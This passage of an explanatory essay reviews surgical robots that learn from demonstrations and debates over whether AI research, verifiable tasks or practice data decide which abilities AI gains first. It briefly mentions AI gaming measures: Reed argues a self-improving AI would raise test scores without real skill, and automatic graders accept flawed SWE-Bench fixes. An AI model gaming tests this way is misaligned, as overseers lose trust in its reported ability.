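The same university's SRT-H, which Ji Woong Kim and colleagues published in 2025, learned from demonstrations instead. It controls a da Vinci robot with two models. One processes the video and generates short instructions in words, including corrections after errors, and the other turns each instruction into movement. The researchers had it perform the stage of a gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. According to The Robot Report, this was a string of 17 tasks lasting minutes, whereas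 the group's robot a year earlier had performed single tasks lasting seconds.

Such a robot can learn from *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that covers the same stage and is also divided into 17 tasks. It contains more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. Some include recoveries from mistakes, which a robot needs to see to learn to correct its own.

SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders in its final test, none of which it had seen before. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that people gave it only routine help. The robot took about five minutes on each, longer than a surgeon would, with comparable results. Eight successes are encouraging but don't rule out a high failure rate, because a robot that failed three times in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about once in 17 tries. The organs came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or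 move with breathing. The robot also did only part of the operation.

In 2026, Yee and colleagues moved to live animals. Surgeons removed the appendixes of four rabbits using ordinary instruments fitted with small motion sensors. This produced 849 demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes. The researchers then trained a policy (a program that turns what the robot senses into movements) and connected it to two general-purpose robot arms. The robot completed appendectomies on three of four other rabbits, each in 15 to 34 seconds of robot control, including the cut with an electrically heated tip. The fourth attempt stopped before the robot touched any tissue because one arm started in a bad position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were well a week later.

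A surgeon placed the instruments and told the robot when to grasp, lift, approach and cut. The researchers had built a program to recognize these four phases from video, but in the live operations its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The robot therefore contributed manual skill and relied on the surgeon's judgment, whereas a language model could offer judgment without manual skill. The rabbit policy contains no language model and starts from a network pretrained only on images. In simulated tests, it easily beat NVIDIA's medical robot model, which never closed its instrument on the tissue.

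Yee and colleagues also compared 31 designs in simulation before choosing one. As they allowed more of the image network to change during training, the policies predicted the surgeon's recorded movements better but became more dangerous. The share of attempts in which an instrument pushed too hard against its entry point rose from 6 to 69 percent. A developer who judged a surgical robot by how well it predicts a surgeon's recorded movements could therefore pick a more dangerous one.

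Other work in 2026 has aimed at smaller jobs. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots at "suture following", in which an assistant manages the thread while the surgeon sews, and reported that this was feasible. Open surgery is closer to most orthopedic work, which surgeons do through an open cut. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) reported the first such operations by robots with a human shape. A robot like this might fit into an ordinary operating room, but its shape is no evidence that it can operate without a person controlling it.

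### What robots do in orthopedics now

Surgeons control every movement of nearly all robots in American operating rooms. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) says this of all of them, but some orthopedic robots cut bone by themselves. In 1992, surgeons in California first used Robodoc, which hollowed out a patient's thighbone for a hip implant. They clamped the bone in place, and the robot followed a plan based on a scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Robodoc for hips in 2008. In 2019 it cleared the robot's successor, TSolution One, to shape the bones for knee replacements while the surgeon watches and can press a stop button. Neither machine needed broad intelligence, because bone is rigid and a scan shows its shape.

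The more common robots leave the cutting to the surgeon. With Stryker's Mako, the surgeon holds a saw attached to a robot arm, and the arm resists if the blade starts to leave the planned area. Zimmer Biomet's ROSA holds a cutting guide in position while the surgeon saws. The surgeon also approves the plan, opens the joint, protects the soft tissue and fits the implant.

Researchers grade surgical robots from Level 0 (no autonomy) to Level 5 (full autonomy). *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial robots at Level 0, while Nelson and colleagues put surgical robots at Level 1, "robot assistance". The disagreement is mostly about what counts as assistance. Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared by 2023 and rated 86 percent of them at Level 1. Only a few reached Level 3, where a robot carries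 out a plan by itself under supervision. The FDA doesn't seem to have cleared any robot that decides for itself where to cut bone.

A language model has cut artificial bone in the laboratory. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a general model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on recordings of 21 knee replacements that surgeons had performed with a commercial robot. The model writes short commands to move, align or cut, each with numerical values, and the software blocks a cut until the saw is properly aligned. In seven trials on a replica knee, it made 36 of 42 cuts successfully.

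Its general knowledge seems to have contributed little by itself. The same Qwen model, trained to write the same commands but without the patient's scan or the live tracking of bones and tools, made only 2 of the 42. Its success rate rose from 5 percent to 12 percent with the scan alone, 68 percent with the tracking alone, and 86 percent with both. A method with no language model made 12 of 42, more than any of the adapted general robot models. Lu and colleagues didn't try their full system without language pretraining, so nobody knows how much the pretraining helped.

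All six failures were in two of the six cuts, which went wrong three times each. So between one and four of the seven knees had every cut right. The model knee also had no blood, muscle or ligaments to get in the way.

### One knee replacement

The table follows a planned knee replacement, the orthopedic operation where robots are most advanced. "Not shown" means there seems to be no published demonstration.

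| Step | In hospitals now | Furthest a machine has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the cuts | Software proposes sizes and angles; the surgeon adjusts and approves them | Done by machine today, with approval |
| 2. Open the knee and hold back soft tissue | Surgeon and assistants | Not shown on a knee; shown on other soft tissue in the laboratory |
| 3. Match the bones to the scan | The surgeon attaches trackers and touches points on the bone; a computer calculates its position | Calculation done by machine today; the rest not shown |
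| 4. Make the six cuts | The surgeon saws with a robot's guidance, or a robot cuts under supervision | Done by machine today from a fixed plan; shown in the laboratory with a learned model |
| 5. Balance the ligaments | A computer measures the gaps; the surgeon decides what to loosen and does it | Measurement done by machine today; loosening not shown |
| 6. Fit trial implants and bend the knee | Surgeon | Not shown |
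| 7. Cement the final implants | Surgeon | Not shown |
| 8. Deal with bleeding or cracked bone | Surgeon | Suction of blood shown in the laboratory; the rest not shown |
| 9. Close the wound | Surgeon | Suturing shown in the laboratory, not on a knee |

The machine performs best at the step that demands the most precision. The rest of the operation is mostly soft-tissue work, fitting, and dealing with whatever goes wrong, and a robot that made six perfect cuts would still need a surgeon for nearly all of it.

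A robot would be less useful for the 78-year-old woman with the broken hip. Bone-cutting robots depend on the bone matching its scan, and a broken piece can move after the scan. A surgeon would have to find the fragments and remove them or put them back in place before anyone could make the planned cuts.

### Will surgery need its own mountain of data?

Nelson and colleagues argue that general practice with robots isn't enough to prepare a model for surgery and that the field needs large amounts of surgical data. The suturing results support this, as does the difference live data made to ArthroCut. On this view, a model that reasons very well about hips would start surgical practice only slightly ahead of one that reasons poorly.

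The opposite view is that surgery will take little extra work given good simulators and general robot models. Two hundred examples are enough to train a model to use a new pair of arms, 135 minutes of recordings were enough for a rabbit's appendix, and 21 operations were enough for most of the cuts in a knee. Training in simulation has worked in a live animal at least once. In 2025, Yonghao Long and colleagues trained a robot entirely in simulation, and it then pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips. If reasoning ability also helped a robot decide what to practice, it might need even less data.

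These successes are for short, narrow tasks, and longer ones need more data. The rabbit robot learned from 135 minutes of demonstrations to do about 22 seconds of work, a ratio of roughly 370 to 1. If the same ratio held for a 90-minute hip replacement, a robot would need about 555 hours of recordings, or 370 operations. This is a very rough estimate, since a robot could reuse some movements and others would be much harder to learn. A large hospital might do that many operations in a year. Adding sensors to ordinary instruments, as Yee and colleagues did, would let surgeons make the recordings without changing how they operate.

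Complications would take longer to cover. If a bone cracks in one of every 100 hip replacements, those 370 recordings would include about four cracks, probably in different places and repaired in different ways. The rabbits were all healthy, and the robot never had to handle an emergency. For complications, the first view looks stronger, unless simulation can supply the rare cases.

Simulated practice may carry over to real surgery sooner for bone than for soft tissue. Yee and colleagues still consider the transfer from simulated to real soft tissue unreliable, and they used their simulator only to choose between designs. Bone keeps its shape, and a scan shows its outline and roughly how dense it is. A developer could have an AI practice on thousands of simulated thighbones and split as many as necessary, but the practice would be useful only if the simulated bones split at the same force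 as real ones, which somebody would have to measure on real bone.

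## Which abilities should arrive first?

Nearly everyone who forecasts AI progress expects AI to master mathematical proof and software well before hip surgery. They disagree about how long surgery and most other work will lag and what will end the lag. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and become expert in every other field soon afterward. Others think AI needs practice data from each field, much of which won't exist until people start using AI in that field. A third group expects AI to improve quickly at verifiable tasks, which a program can check, without becoming superhuman at much else.

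### AI research first, then everything else

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, makes the first forecast, in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people in every other field. A reader objected that the scenario hardly argued for the step from AI research to other fields. One of its authors agreed, said the group hadn't gotten around to making that argument, and gave two basic reasons to expect the step. First, research involves long projects in many different situations, so an AI that is superhuman at it must have skills of agency, such as planning ahead and changing course after a failure. These skills should transfer fairly well. Second, once AI needs less data than people do, it can quickly learn whatever a new field requires.

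The office-work experiment supports the first reason somewhat, because the model's habits of planning and checking carried over to software repair. The second reason depends on an AI learning a profession from less experience than a person needs, which no AI has yet shown it can do.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo says that AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress will then speed up, and weaknesses such as the need for so much data "will melt away relatively quickly". He sees a more than 50 percent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

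Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at about 20 percent. Erdil doubts the feedback loop because developers would have a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data, so many successive generations of AI would each have to find much more efficient ways to use both. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed them both, used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined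 tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

The rest of the case is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of hard problems through great persistence and by connecting ideas from neighboring fields. Patel thinks this approach will be even more effective in AI research, because developers care mainly about whether a training method works and much less about why. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

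Neither Patel nor Kokotajlo says much about manual skill. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably beat the best experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. She said robots might be doing the physical work needed to build more AI only a year or two later. On that schedule, AI would be able to perform surgery soon after it could plan it.

### Practice that nobody has recorded

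Reed (2026) accepts in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that other fields will quickly follow. Reed argues that models get good at what they practice, and that developers have no data to let them practice most things.

Reed guesses that without the internet, getting AI to write software as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor, and thinks most tasks now lack the kind of data the internet provided for software. Online code is itself the work that programmers produce. There may be plenty of text about other tasks, but it describes the work or gives advice on it without recording the steps.

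By this test, tax returns are closer to software than to surgery, because a finished return is the work itself, while an operation note only describes the operation. Most returns are confidential, however.

Reed doesn't think better sample efficiency or simulation would solve the problem. A model that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing when it has no examples. In simulation, an AI in a data center can't tell whether it has improved at a task it doesn't yet understand, and business data come from the choices of customers and rivals, which nobody knows until they make them. Reed plans for weeks before playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finds the plan useless within five minutes. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI that improved itself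 in isolation would raise its test scores without becoming more capable at the work.

The argument about other people's choices applies more to an audit, where an auditor decides which explanation to accept, than to an operation on a thighbone. For surgery, the obstacle is mostly the shortage of measurements and recordings.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI has to learn much of a job inside real organizations. That takes time, and people may not want an AI to learn on them. Narayanan also separates tasks by how much harm a mistake can do. An AI that writes a research report can make mistakes without doing much harm, because somebody reads the report before acting on it, while an AI that shops for its user spends real money.

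The same distinction applies within orthopedics. A hospital could have an AI draft a plan for every hip fracture and a surgeon approve or correct each one. The AI's early mistakes would do little harm to any patient, and the corrections would become training data. An AI that performed the surgery itself couldn't learn as safely, because its mistakes could injure patients before a surgeon corrected them.

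Some delays don't depend on ability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) points out that new medical treatments need trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Even if an AI designed a better hip implant tomorrow, no one could measure its ten-year failure rate before 2036. Narayanan also says developers can't supply doctors' unwritten knowledge from the lab, and expects AI to take decades to transform the economy.

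### Fast where a program can check

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at engineering large AI systems. Much of that work can be measured, for example by how many tokens a chip processes per second or how much an answer costs. Lambert even thinks AI could automate research on network design and data selection in two to three years, though only for models like today's.

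This is close to Patel's forecast for AI research, but Lambert draws a different conclusion. Lambert expects faster engineering to make models cheaper and experiments easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". In this view, AI may spread widely through the economy without showing any economically valuable superhuman abilities outside math and coding. Lambert also expects many discoveries in biology and chemistry that connect the work of small groups of scientists who rarely talk to each other.

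Narayanan also expects AI to get good at verifiable tasks first. AI could soon make itself faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to measure. But nobody has a clear test of creativity, so developers can't easily train AI for it.

In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Matthew Barnett discuss a different way to predict the order, based on how much people vary in each ability. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much computing to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion, counting better software as well as hardware. Human brains differ far less than that, so evolution can't have done much to improve people at chess. Nearly everybody can assemble furniture about equally well, which suggests that evolution has refined the underlying skills and that they will be hard to automate. This argument extends Moravec's paradox and implies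 that most manual work will be automated late. Erdil calls it a tendency with exceptions. Surgical skill may be one, since surgeons differ in their results, but it builds on an ability to handle objects that nearly everybody has.

### Objections and replies

Critics of Patel's essay focus on measurement. In an online reply, Cindy Wu argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel replies that several good measures already exist, including how accurately a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open math problems it solves.

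These are good measures of a learner, but none of them shows whether a model can treat a patient. Even in software, where measurement ought to be easy, Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real programs. If automatic grades can differ this much from maintainers' judgments, a developer who tests a model in a simulated hospital could badly misjudge its ability.

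Patel's more important reply is that learning algorithms are general even when researchers develop them on narrow tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on high school math and simple programs, and those models are now useful in many fields. A lab that improved its algorithms using only games and proofs might therefore build a model that is better at learning surgery.

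The history supports this, but it doesn't remove Reed's problem. The algorithm carried over from one field to another, but a transformer still had to train on images before it could generate one. So Patel gives a good reason to expect AI to learn surgery from fewer cases, though it will probably still need some, for the reason Reed gives.

How long the remaining cases would delay an AI depends on how many it needs. Cotra suggested, purely as an illustration, that 10 million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. If the same were true of hip replacement, and 200 hospitals each contributed 70 operations a year, collecting 10,000 cases would take about nine months, while 10 million would take about 700 years. With a reduction that large, the delay would be short even if Reed is right that AI must learn in the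 field.

Reed has two objections to the idea that a fast learner could pick up each job on arrival. First, a lab can't tell which learning algorithm is best without testing it on a wide range of real problems. Second, developers still seem to add abilities one at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, says each one takes an engineer about a week and is meant to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Reed asks why companies would pay for that if training in one field readily improved others. The office-work experiment offers some evidence of such transfer, but its gain of about six points is small compared with what Patel and Kokotajlo expect.

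Both sides use the history of training data to support their case. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. This seems to support Reed, who also credits data quality for most gains in efficiency. Patel replies that the data improved mostly through better filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. That approach works for text that already exists, but no filter can recover a surgeon's hand movements from a dataset that never included them.

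The philosopher Toby Ord raises a further objection, about mathematics itself. He writes that AI can increasingly prove things, but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new areas. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar reward, without either ability. This is a fair answer for AI research, where a long list of well-defined experiments may be enough, but it is less convincing for surgery, because a surgeon often has to work out what the problem is from a frightened patient and an incomplete record.

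### A test that could settle it

Cotra and Narayanan agreed that evidence about transfer would distinguish their views. An AI that became good at messy real-world tasks by training on games, simulations and a company's internal work would count against Narayanan's speed limit. Narayanan said the most convincing experiment would be to develop any real-world ability "purely (or mostly) in a lab". His examples were driving a car, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

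Cotra pointed out that outsiders would find the test hard to run because they don't know what a model has trained on. A developer could run an orthopedic version by training one model on textbooks, simulated patients and unrelated work, and training a copy on the records of real fracture patients as well. Surgeons would then compare the two models' plans for new patients without knowing which model wrote which plan. If the plans were equally good, real practice would matter less than Reed and Narayanan believe, at least for planning.

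Cotra proposed some easier observations, and Narayanan agreed that they would shift his views too. One was an agent that reliably handled shopping or wedding planning, even if checking everything three times made it too slow and expensive to sell. Another was a general personal assistant in 2025 or 2026 that worked well enough from the start for people to want it. Companies now offer personal agents, but Lambert attributes the appeal of Meta's agent, Muse, to a better understanding of how agents work, not to a more capable model. This roughly matches Narayanan's expectation that companies would learn from users how to build the product.

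Surgery may offer the clearest partial evidence that an AI can learn a physical ability in a lab. One robot trained entirely in simulation and then handled tissue in a live animal, although each task was short. Driving is the clearest counterexample so far, because developers have needed years on real roads.

Cotra and Narayanan also disagree about why agents are unreliable. Narayanan treats reliability as separate from capability and thinks improving it will probably take a long time. Cotra suspects that most of the unreliability comes from one or two missing abilities, especially noticing one's own mistakes and learning from little data. If so, agents could become more reliable in many fields at once when developers add those abilities. This would matter a lot in surgery, where an AI that noticed its own errors could stop and call a surgeon.

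### What has happened so far

Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI has progressed more slowly at work that is harder to check. In November 2026, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, and surgical robots have done only parts of operations without a surgeon steering them.

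Reliability has also lagged. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The group's measures include consistency, because an agent that scores 70 percent might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail at random three times in ten on any task. A hospital might be able to use the first kind of agent for the tasks it always gets right, but it couldn't safely use the second without checking all of its work.

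This record shows that abilities don't all arrive together. It doesn't refute Patel, who says GPT-6 is still a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He and Kokotajlo expect other fields to catch up only after AI has automated AI research, which hasn't happened yet.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared progress across fields more systematically, by estimating models' 50 percent time horizons on nine existing tests. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The table shows the results by type of work.

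| Work | 50 percent time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest math, software | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful, because longer videos are barely harder | Not meaningful |

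Computer use was therefore behind but improving just as fast. If software tasks stood at 100 minutes and computer use at 2, computer use would need between five and six doublings to reach 100 minutes. That would take a little under two years at one doubling every four months, but more than nine years at the pace of driving. A field's speed of improvement matters more than its starting point, and driving, the only physical activity in the comparison, improved the slowest.

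These estimates are rough. METR warns that developers can train for tests more easily than for real work, and that researchers may choose to write tests in fields where AI is about to improve. Nursing and management, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are almost absent from the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now describes any software measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, because the test set has too few tasks that long. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

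Surgery also requires a success rate far above 50 percent. In the formula METR uses, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time a task doubles in length. Raising the success rate from 50 to 99 percent therefore requires tasks about 200 times shorter, so a model that succeeds half the time on 100-minute tasks would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 30 seconds. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, it would take about two and a half years to reach 99 percent on the 100-minute tasks. This is only an extrapolation from software, and METR doesn't publish figures for 99 percent, which would take many more tasks to measure. But it suggests that a field where errors do serious harm could lag by years even if AI learned it as quickly as any other.

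### When would AI replace surgeons?

AI researchers have answered this question in three large surveys, and on average they expected surgery to arrive late. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 survey, gives a median date of 2053 for surgery, compared with 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for retail work and 2049 for writing a bestselling book.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In both, the expected date for AI to do a surgeon's work was later than 2053, the estimate from the 2016 survey. The dates for truck drivers and retail workers were also later than in 2016. The date for surgeons was about six years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, but the margin of error on that shift runs from a few months to more than eleven years.

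The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives medians for several other milestones in years from 2023. The table converts them to dates and compares them with what has happened.

| Milestone | Median date in 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Apparently not done |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Proving done; choosing still in doubt |
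| Solve a famous open math problem | 2050 | Done |
| Replace surgeons | After 2053 | Not done |
| Replace AI researchers | Later than surgeons | Not done, but AI leads part of the work |

The researchers expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a famous math problem, but AI solved the problem 24 years earlier than they predicted. They also expected AI to replace surgeons before AI researchers, whereas Patel, Kokotajlo and Lambert all expect much of AI research to be automated within a few years. When asked which occupation AI would replace last, participants most often named one in computing or mathematics. They seem to have underestimated how much easier a task becomes for AI when a program can check the result.

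According to AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, the forecast date for automating AI researchers' work moved 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

The dates for surgeons deserve little trust, because the answers depended heavily on the wording. Participants gave a median of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation that well. These two dates can't both be right, since occupations such as surgery consist of tasks. The question about surgeons was in the set about occupations, where people gave later dates. Asking for a year instead of a probability also cut the expected wait for machines that can do every task from 34 years to 17.

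Newer surveys have also underestimated AI's progress in software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on a test of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

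Such misses don't justify moving every date earlier. Truck driving was on the 2016 list for 2027, and researchers later predicted a later date. Forecasters have been too cautious about work that a program can check, and may have been too hopeful about some work in the physical world.

### Six tasks in order

None of these forecasters has ranked the accountant's and the surgeon's tasks, so the table ranks them by applying the forecasters' reasoning. A task counts as arrived when AI does it about as well as a qualified professional. Tasks with the same number should arrive at about the same time.

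| Task | AI research first | Practice data | Verifiable tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a tax return | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Answering orthopedic exam questions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading a fracture image | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Planning an operation | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Defending an audit | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Performing an operation | 6 | 6 | 4 |

If Patel and Kokotajlo are right, the order hardly matters. Models already do well on exam questions and, with software, on tax returns. The other three desk tasks should follow together soon after AI automates AI research. Operating on patients would come last, perhaps a year or two later if Cotra is right about robots.

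Reed's argument implies that abilities should arrive first for tasks with the most recorded practice. Exam questions come first because the task itself is written text, and reading X-rays comes next because doctors have labeled many thousands of them. Tax returns are mostly confidential, but a developer can generate practice clients. Hospitals have millions of records of surgical plans and patient outcomes, though with gaps. Audits leave letters and a final bill, but little record of why the auditor conceded one point and not another. Data on surgeons' movements is the scarcest, and errors in those movements do the most harm.

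If abilities arrive in order of how easily a program can check the results, the bottom of the ranking is surprising, because operating should arrive before surgical planning. A sensor can measure within seconds whether a cut is in the right place, and a simulator can score thousands of cuts overnight. Nobody can check a surgical plan that quickly. An audit at least produces a figure, although it is slow and the result depends on the auditor. This order holds only for the parts of an operation that a sensor can score, such as cutting bone, and Lambert makes no such claim about surgery.

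AI can already do three of the tasks, at least in part, which allows a small test of the predicted orders. Systems built to read X-rays matched clinicians at finding fractures by 2022. General models caught up with senior residents on written exams in 2025. Models completed full tax returns in 2026, when they wrote and tested their own software. Reed's argument best matches this order, because fracture images and exam questions both came before returns, whereas ranking by ease of checking put returns in a tie for first.

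Three tasks are a very small sample, though, and they are judged by different standards. A model can match a resident while getting a fifth of the exam questions wrong, but a single error makes a tax return wrong. The systems that read fractures are also specialized, and general models still have trouble with images. Success at reading scans has not replaced radiologists either. Narayanan points out that their numbers have grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted, about a decade ago, that they would be nearly extinct within five years.

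Audits and surgical plans would make a better test, because the three forecasts disagree about them and AI has mastered neither. It would be strong evidence for Patel's view if AI became good at defending audits soon after it automated AI research, before any developer had collected many records of real audits. If surgical planning improved mainly in AI from developers with access to hospital records, while audits lagged, Reed's view would look more likely. If robots learned to cut bone unaided while AI still planned operations poorly, ease of checking would be the more likely explanation.
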